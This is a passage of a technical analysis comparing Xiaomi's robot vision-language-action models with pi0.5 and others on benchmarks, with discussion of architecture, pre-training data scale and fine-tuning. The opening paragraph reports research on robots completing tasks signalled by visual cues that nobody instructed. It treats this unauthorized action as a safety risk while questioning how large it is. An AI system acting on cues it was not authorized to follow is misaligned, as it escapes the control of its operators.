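When instructed to follow the cue, Xiaomi's model completed the indicated task 40.6% of the time, compared with 55.5% for π0.5 and 61.2% for the best model. When the instruction and the cue indicated different tasks, none of the seven models ever completed the cue's task, but the cues still interfered with the instructed one. Xiaomi's model completed the instructed task 88.9% of the time, about 10 points less often than without cues, and only one other model had a larger drop.

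With no instruction, Xiaomi's model completed the cue's task in 32.4% of trials, the second-lowest rate of the seven models. Qian and colleagues treat this as a safety risk because the robot acted without authorization. But the figure may overstate how often models follow cues. OpenVLA-OFT completed the task in 59.8% of these trials, even though it never successfully followed a cue when told to and seldom detected one when asked. Fei and colleagues also saw it complete LIBERO tasks without instructions, so it may have inferred the task from the scene rather than the cue. Running Xiaomi's model with neither an instruction nor a cue would show how much of its 32.4% has the same explanation.

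### RoboDojo

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 robot models on 42 simulated two-arm tasks. Universities and a non-profit foundation run the benchmark, without money or staff from companies. The tasks cover five abilities. Generalization tasks take place partly in cluttered scenes with unfamiliar backgrounds and lighting. Precision tasks include inserting tubes into narrow holes, and long tasks include tidying a desk. In memory tasks, the robot has to use something it can no longer see. Open tasks combine familiar skills in ways absent from the training data.

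The training data contain 100 demonstrations for each of 34 tasks, plus 100 recordings in varied scenes, for about 21 hours in total. The open tasks have no demonstrations. Chen and colleagues trained most models three times and tested each version 50 times per task, so a typical result is based on 6,300 trials. They report the success rate and a score out of 100 that gives credit for partial progress. Skilled operators also steered the simulated arms by hand under the same rules to provide a human comparison.

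| Success rate | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | π0.5 | X-VLA | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 5.56% | 8.17% | 6.78% | 17.00% | 87.83% |
| Precision | 4.58% | 5.50% | 12.00% | 18.83% | 64.00% |
| Long tasks | 6.92% | 14.67% | 9.75% | 23.67% | 74.25% |
| Memory | 3.67% | 4.56% | 3.56% | 6.56% | 74.33% |
| Open | 0.17% | 1.67% | 0.50% | 3.58% | 79.75% |
| Average | 4.18% | 6.91% | 6.52% | 13.93% | 76.03% |
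| Average score (out of 100) | 6.93 | 11.41 | 10.13 | 20.07 | 80.42 |

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the sixth-highest average score of the 30 models. π0.5 leads it in average success by nearly seven standard errors. Repeated runs of Xiaomi's model on different graphics cards, using one layout per task, changed its average by about half a point, which is also much less than π0.5's lead. On the open tasks, Xiaomi's model succeeded twice in 1,200 trials.

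*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports results for the successor, which Xiaomi trained on far more data and tested under the official protocol. The best model in Chen and colleagues' original ranking, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, averaged 13.07 points and 8.80% success. On 15 July 2026, the *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* project page still listed 8.80% as the second-best success rate.

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 also did worse in unfamiliar scenes here. On the generalization tasks, its score fell 92%, from 13.81 in the standard scenes to 1.05 in the randomized ones. π0.5's score fell 72%, from 20.92 to 5.82. As on LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 kept more of its performance when the scene changed.

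Chen and colleagues also tested ten models on real robots. The 18 tasks used three types of two-armed robot, with 100 demonstrations and ten trials per task. Three people scored each trial without knowing which model controlled the robot. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 came fourth, with a score of 7.9 and 7 successes in 180 trials (3.9%). π0.5 came first, with a score of 22.9 and 23 successes (12.8%), while human operators succeeded every time. The difference in success rate between Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and π0.5 is about three standard errors. The models in second and third place had 13 and 8 successes, too close to Xiaomi-Robotics-0's 7 to rank the three with confidence.

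One of the 18 tasks was taking apart a Lego structure and putting the pieces into a bowl. Xiaomi's model had 338 hours of Lego disassembly in its pre-training, yet it failed all ten trials and scored 0.7 points out of 100. π0.5 succeeded once and scored 14.8. Ten trials is a small sample, and the robot, cameras and structures differed from Xiaomi's. Even so, the result suggests that what the model learned from those 338 hours doesn't transfer easily to another robot.

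Chen and colleagues chose the training settings, and Xiaomi's engineers might have chosen better ones. But a lack of training steps is unlikely to explain the result. In simulation, Xiaomi's model was trained for 100,000 steps and π0.5 for 60,000, with the same number of samples per step. Xiaomi also reprinted the score of 6.93 in its report on the successor without disputing it.

### Why the rankings differ

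LIBERO has become so easy that it no longer separates good models. When every model fails in fewer than 4% of trials, a small improvement on a few long tasks can decide the ranking. Across the six models Wang and colleagues tested, ordinary LIBERO scores had a correlation of −0.37 with success under non-language changes. Six models are too few for that number to mean much, but it doesn't support using LIBERO to judge robustness. For the successor, Xiaomi reported scores on four other benchmarks, including RoboDojo, and none on LIBERO, CALVIN or SimplerEnv.

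Results also depend on the amount and variety of training demonstrations. A model can do well on LIBERO by memorizing a narrow range of scenes, because the test uses the same range. In RoboDojo, one set of demonstrations has to cover dozens of very different tasks, so the model depends more on its pre-training. The narrow range of Xiaomi's own recordings could explain why Xiaomi-Robotics-0 excels after tuning on one narrow benchmark but struggles to adapt to many tasks at once, though nobody has tested this by changing the pre-training data.

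The most useful score for choosing a model comes from the test closest to the planned work. CALVIN is relevant to a fixed arm that carries out sequences of familiar tasks, and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 scores well on it. RoboDojo is closer to the work of a two-armed robot that must learn many tasks from about 100 demonstrations each. On that benchmark, π0.5 scores higher than Xiaomi-Robotics-0, both in simulation and on real robots. Xiaomi's towel and Lego tests were designed to measure throughput when the robot keeps moving while the model computes, which neither benchmark measures.

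### What the scores reveal about the architecture

The RoboDojo results for π0 and π0.5 show that crediting a model's score to its architecture is misleading. Both use the same VLM and connect it to the action module layer by layer, and Chen and colleagues tuned them with the same batch size and number of steps. Yet π0 scored 3.48 and π0.5 scored 11.41. Most of that difference probably comes from how Physical Intelligence trained them.

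The simplest model in *StarVLA-α* is further evidence for this point. It adds regression to the VLM that Xiaomi started from, without a diffusion transformer, pre-training on robot data or proprioceptive state.

| Test | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | *StarVLA-α* |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 98.7% | 97.9% |
| SimplerEnv, visual matching | 85.5% | 76.0% |
| SimplerEnv, variant aggregation | 74.7% | 70.2% |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX | 79.2% | 64.6% |
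| RoboDojo, simulation | 4.18% | 3.24% |
| RoboDojo, real robots | 3.9% | 1.7% |

(The LIBERO figure is the average of the model's four set scores. The *StarVLA-α* table prints 98.8%, which doesn't match them.)

Together, Xiaomi's additions raise scores by less than a point on LIBERO and on RoboDojo's simulated tasks. They may help more on SimplerEnv, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the action module, the robot data and the tuning. Regression and flow matching perform similarly in *StarVLA-α*, which suggests that the action module isn't the main source of any gain.

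Some evidence suggests that architecture matters more for robustness than for ordinary scores. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares two models that each join a frozen VLM to a small action module. The model that passes information between the two parts in a new way scored 18.3 points higher on LIBERO-Plus, and the paper attributes the gap to this method. But that model also has a planner that rewrites instructions before they reach the action module, which helps with one of the seven kinds of change the benchmark tests. Wu, Liao and colleagues varied only the connection and found differences of less than three points on the same benchmark.

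The effect of a design choice is most obvious in the memory results. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 receives only the current images. In one RoboDojo task, an object disappears on a conveyor and the robot must later pick a matching one, but the model has no record of the first object. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA receives six earlier images and succeeded in 12.11% of memory trials, compared with 3.67% for Xiaomi-Robotics-0. Xiaomi's successor model, which also receives no earlier images, beat Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA on the other four abilities but reached only 6.56% on memory.

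## Enlarging the design: the evidence from Xiaomi-Robotics-1

Xiaomi-Robotics-1, which Xiaomi introduced in July 2026, succeeds more than three times as often as Xiaomi-Robotics-0 on RoboDojo's simulated tasks. It has a deeper action module, a different training method and about 50 times as much pre-training data. Xiaomi's experiments show that the data made a large difference, but they don't show whether the deeper module made any.

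Xiaomi released Xiaomi-Robotics-1 openly on 5 August, with code for post-training on real robots, deployment and benchmark tests, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). Outside teams can build on either model. The table compares the February model, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, with the 5B version of Xiaomi-Robotics-1, which has a VLM of the same size.

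| | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (5B) |
|---|---|---|
| VLM | Qwen3-VL, 4.4 billion | Qwen3-VL, 4.4 billion |
| Connection | KV cache of the last 16 layers | KV cache of all 36 layers |
| Action module | 16 layers, 0.27 billion (estimate) | 36 layers, 0.6 billion |
| Flow-matching steps | 5 | 5 |
| Choice Policies | First step of pre-training only | Pre-training and post-training |
| VLM while the new action module learns | Frozen | Keeps learning |
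| Vision-language data in post-training | None | 5% of samples |
| Movement data in pre-training | About 1,900 hours, at 30 steps per second | More than 100,000 hours |

Xiaomi kept the new action module narrower than the VLM for speed, but the extra layers add back some of the time that the February design saved. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* includes neither a latency measurement nor a comparison with a shallower module, so it is unknown how much the added depth slows the model or improves its performance.

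Xiaomi also uses "post-training" differently now. For the February model, it meant adapting the model to a single robot. For the successor, it covers many robots and household tasks, and Xiaomi calls the later adaptation to a particular job "fine-tuning".

### Training both parts together

The successor has no stage in which the VLM is frozen. Xiaomi trains both networks from the start with one combined loss:

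$$L = L_{\text{Flow}} + L_{\text{Regression}} + \lambda L_{\text{NTP}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

$L_{\text{Flow}}$ is the action module's flow-matching error. $L_{\text{Regression}}$ is the Choice Policies loss, which trains the VLM to propose action chunks and score them. $L_{\text{NTP}}$ is the next-token prediction error on questions, captions and other vision-language samples, which make up a tenth of the pre-training mixture.

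Xiaomi mentions no gradient block between the networks, so the flow-matching error presumably adjusts the VLM as well. In February, Xiaomi avoided this during pre-training, when the action module's weights were still random. Adjusting the VLM this way may be safer now because the regression loss gives it a direct signal about actions from the first step. Xiaomi says it included that loss to speed up convergence. It didn't publish a comparison between joint training and the old sequence.

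Keeping some vision-language data in post-training addresses a weakness of the February recipe, which dropped such data just as it unfroze the VLM. Xiaomi reports no question-answering scores for Xiaomi-Robotics-1, so it is hard to say whether a 5% share is enough.

### Copying from the VLM's action tokens

Xiaomi removed the VLM's action tokens from the February model before adding the action module. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 was trained jointly, with both present, so its cache also holds keys and values for the action and score tokens. Performance got worse when Xiaomi let the action module attend to the action-related entries.

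Xiaomi suspects that the VLM's proposals are so useful that the module learns to copy them instead of using the images. The action tokens contain nearly everything needed to write out a movement that the VLM has already worked out. Copying that movement is easier than finding the corner of a towel among hundreds of image tokens, and it quickly reduces the flow-matching error. But if the VLM's best proposal puts the gripper 2 cm from the corner, a module that copies it will also miss by 2 cm, even though the images show where the corner is. As copying reduces the training error, less of that error remains to train the module to use the images.

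Xiaomi fixes this by excluding these tokens from the module's attention, so the module attends only to the images and the instruction. As with the February model, the software can omit the action tokens when running the robot, so the VLM's proposals require computation only during training.

The February model had a similar problem with its action prefix, and there too Xiaomi responded by limiting what the module could attend to.

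The evidence for copying is weaker this time. Xiaomi gives no figures for the performance loss and presents its explanation as a hypothesis. The action tokens also contain several rival proposals, and this mixture might hurt performance even without copying. A simple test would be to replace the cached action tokens with tokens from a different scene. If the module's movement then followed the substituted tokens instead of the images, Xiaomi's explanation would be right.

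### 100,000 hours without a robot

Xiaomi recorded most of the new data without robots. People used handheld grippers fitted with cameras, called Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI) devices, to do ordinary tasks in homes, shops, offices, factories and outdoors. The recordings cover more than 1,700 scenarios, according to the project page for *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*. Recording data this way is much cheaper than steering a robot remotely, and people can easily move from room to room.

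Labelling is the next bottleneck, because someone normally has to cut each recording into tasks and write an instruction for each task. Xiaomi instead cut the recordings into clips of equal length and had a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model describe how the grippers and objects changed in each clip, such as a cup moving from the table into the sink. Labelling the whole collection took about two weeks.

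These descriptions are more precise than the commands people give. "Tidy the table" doesn't specify what moves first or where it goes, while a description written after the fact states the result of that clip. The model therefore learns which movements turn the current scene into the described one.

Post-training then has to adapt the model from handheld grippers to robot arms and from descriptions to commands. It uses about 10,000 hours of recordings. More than 7,200 hours come from Xiaomi's own two-armed and mobile robots in homes, and over 1,000 hours are UMI recordings with instructions that people checked or wrote. The rest comes from public robot datasets. To make the handheld data useful for robots, Xiaomi aligned the grippers' coordinate systems so that moving forward produces similar numbers on every device.

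### Household tasks in unfamiliar places

To test the effect of the amount of data, Xiaomi pre-trained the 5B version on different fractions of a smaller set of about 20,000 hours. It post-trained each resulting model in the same way, then ran the robots in new places with new objects. The four tasks were putting away shoes, packing a bag, organizing a table and tidying a sofa. All four appear in the post-training data, so only the places and objects were new.

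| Pre-training data | Hours | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-VL) | 0 | 26% |
| 12.5% | 2,500 | 53% |
| 50% | 10,000 | 69% |
| 100% | 20,000 | 75% |

The model in the first row still went through post-training on robot data, but it never succeeded with the shoes. The model pre-trained on all 20,000 hours succeeded at that task 75% of the time.

The first 2,500 hours raised the average by 27 points, and the next 17,500 raised it by 22. Xiaomi sees no sign of saturation, a reasonable conclusion up to 20,000 hours. It hasn't published the same test for the full 100,000 hours, so the effect of the other 80,000 is unknown.

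In a second experiment, Xiaomi pre-trained three sizes of the model on the same 20,000 hours.

| Version | Total parameters | Average success | Success with shoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 2.6 billion | 61% | 58% |
| 5B | 5.1 billion | 75% | 75% |
| 10B | 10.5 billion | 79% | 92% |

The VLM and the action module grow together in these versions, so the results don't show which of the two should be larger. Xiaomi also doesn't state the number of trials behind the averages. With 100 trials per model, the 4-point gap between the 5B and 10B versions would have a standard error of about 6 points. The gap would need nearly 900 trials per model to reach two standard errors. On the sofa task, the 10B version was slightly behind, at 77% against 80%.

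### A larger model or more data

Xiaomi concludes that data is the main bottleneck, because the error in predicted movements varied more with the amount of data than with model size. The Decoder gives the same interpretation in the title of its article, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models when training robots*.

The robots' success rates support it less clearly. Xiaomi varied the amount of data by a factor of eight but the model's size only by a factor of four. Each doubling of the data, from 2,500 up to 20,000 hours, added about 7 points on average, while each doubling of the parameters added about 9. Going from 2B to 5B parameters added 14 points, more than twice the gain from going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours.

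Whether to collect more data or use a larger model depends on how much data a developer already has. With 2,500 or 5,000 hours, the 5B version's error on recordings kept out of training fell at first and then rose again, a sign that it had begun to memorize its training data. A larger model would probably make that worse, so a developer with this little data should collect more. At 20,000 hours, moving up from a 2B model looks worthwhile, but the measured gain beyond 5B is too small to distinguish from chance.

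The 17,500 hours that raised success from 53% to 75% would take one person almost nine years to record full-time, but they only have to be recorded once, whereas a larger model takes longer to compute every chunk. At the 60 trillion operations per second assumed earlier for an RTX 4090, the 10B version's VLM would need about 88 milliseconds to process 300 tokens, twice as long as the 5B version's. The 10B version's weights would also fill 21 of the card's 24 GB. The 5B version is therefore the largest sensible choice for a robot that has to react quickly on such a card.

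Most laboratories can't record thousands of hours of data, but they can choose a starting model, and Xiaomi's fine-tuning test is more relevant to that choice.

### Learning four new tasks

Xiaomi fine-tuned Xiaomi-Robotics-1, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and π0.5 on four tasks that its own robot recordings didn't include. The tasks were packing a phone and its manual into a box and closing the lid; refilling a printer with paper; loading a washing machine; and packing the objects named in an instruction. The full training set had 144 hours across all four tasks, and a smaller set had 36. Each model had ten trials per task.

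Xiaomi plots the older model's results in a chart and describes only some of them in the text. Where the text gives no exact figure, the older model's column below shows a limit instead.

| Task | Xiaomi-Robotics-0, 36 hours | π0.5, 36 hours | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, 36 hours | π0.5, 144 hours | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, 144 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone packing | Below 70% | 30% | 70% | 40% | 80% |
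| Printer refilling | At most 20% | 20% | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| Laundry loading | 0% | 40% | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| Box packing | – | 70% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | At most 45% | 40% | 75% | 53% | 85% |

The limit on the older model's average is calculated from the rows above it, assuming the model packed every box correctly. With 144 hours, it also reached 100% on box packing.

Each row covers only ten trials, so a single row is weak evidence. The successor's apparent decline on the printer task, for example, is a difference of one trial. Each average covers 40 trials, and the successor's lead over π0.5 is more than three standard errors with either training set. The successor also did better with 36 hours of recordings than π0.5 did with 144.

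Changing the starting model from π0.5 to Xiaomi-Robotics-1 raised success by 35 points with the smaller set of demonstrations. Recording four times as much data raised it by only 10 to 13 points, a gain that could still be due to chance. A laboratory with a few dozen hours of demonstrations should therefore try a better starting model before it spends months recording more. The advantage may not be as large on other robots, because Xiaomi probably tested on the same kinds of robot that supplied its 7,200 hours of post-training data, and π0.5 did not have that benefit.

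A new place can still require a lot of local data. Xiaomi has been testing the successor in an apartment building for its employees. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位's article *人形机器人开始拼真活，光跑跳翻跟头的路子走不远了* (2026) describes an uncut 32-minute video in which a robot does more than 50 chores in three rooms. A separate agent system decides what to do next and checks the rooms at the end. To prepare, the team collected hundreds of hours of additional data, some by steering the robot remotely on site and some from people pushing it or taking over from it. One successful video doesn't give a failure rate, but the preparation suggests that even 100,000 hours of pre-training weren't enough to make the model ready for this job.

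### New wiring or new data

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 clearly learns new tasks better than Xiaomi-Robotics-0. Delay handling doesn't explain the difference, because Xiaomi fine-tuned both models with its asynchronous recipe. But several other differences could. The newer model's action module is more than twice as deep, Xiaomi trained the model's two networks together, and it used far more data. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 also started fine-tuning after thousands of hours of practice on household robots, while Xiaomi-Robotics-0 started from its pre-trained checkpoint. Loading a washing machine requires a mobile robot, and Xiaomi's own recordings for Xiaomi-Robotics-0 covered only Lego and towels.

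In the household test, where the wiring stayed the same, changing the pre-training data raised the model's result from 26% to 75%, so new data could account for the whole improvement over Xiaomi-Robotics-0. The wiring may still have contributed. In experiments by Fang and colleagues and by Wu, Liao and colleagues, connecting every layer instead of only the VLM's output added about two points, and the February model already connected 16 layers.

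Simulation results are also consistent with the improvement coming from data. On RoboCasa365, a benchmark set in kitchens, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded 80.2% of the time on familiar single-step tasks, compared with 79.4% for ABot-M0.6, the best earlier model overall. The gap was much larger on combinations of steps that were absent from the training data, at 32.1% against 7.9%. Broad pre-training should help most with unfamiliar combinations, but the two models also differ in architecture.

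Xiaomi could separate the causes by training the successor with a 16-layer action module on the same 20,000 hours and repeating the household test. If success stayed near 75%, the shallower module would be the better choice for a moving robot because it is faster.
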